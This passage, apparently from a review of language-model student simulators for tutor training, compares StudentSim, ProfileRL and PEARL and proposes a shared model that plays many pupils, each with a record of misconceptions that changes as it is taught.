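StudentSim's experiments in English and maths give some idea of what training adds to a profile, because GPT-5.4 and the untrained Qwen model received the same prompt, which included the student's results. The untrained model's fidelity was 0.513 in English and 0.492 in maths, compared with 0.562 and 0.638 for the trained model. A profile therefore seems to work better with a model that has learned how students behave. The experiments don't include a trained simulator without the profile, so they can't show how much the profile contributes.

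ProfileRL points the same way, since its profiles helped little until Duan and colleagues trained the profile writer and the simulator together.

*PEARL* comes close to the full combination on the memory side. Its simulator updates a mastery state during the lesson, predicts what kind of move the student will make next (such as an attempt, a request for help or an off-task remark), and writes a reply to fit. It also shows the assumed mastery, so a developer can check what the reply was based on. Its ratings compare it with a differently built simulator, so they don't isolate the effect of the changing state.

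None of the four systems in the table combines a model trained to act as a student with a record that changes as someone teaches it. Liu and colleagues' other experiment suggests how to build one. They trained each model on ten misconceptions at once, to represent what an experienced tutor knows about students' errors. With enough examples, the models reproduced the misconceptions and still solved problems correctly when asked to, and their overall accuracy rose from 93% to 98%. At 80 examples of each misconception, only one of the ten had reached the 90% target, so the models needed more.

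A shared model of that kind could play many pupils, and each pupil's record would specify which misconception to use. When the teacher explained the range update, a separate check would change that one label in the pupil's record, and the pupil would start solving those problems correctly. This would preserve most of the cost advantage that Jin and colleagues claimed for records, because adding a pupil would require writing another file rather than training another model.

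The same model has also learned the right method, so that method could leak in the usual way. A developer could test for this by changing one label in the middle of a lesson and checking whether only the errors tied to that label disappear. Repeating the test after fifty messages would show whether the remaining errors last.
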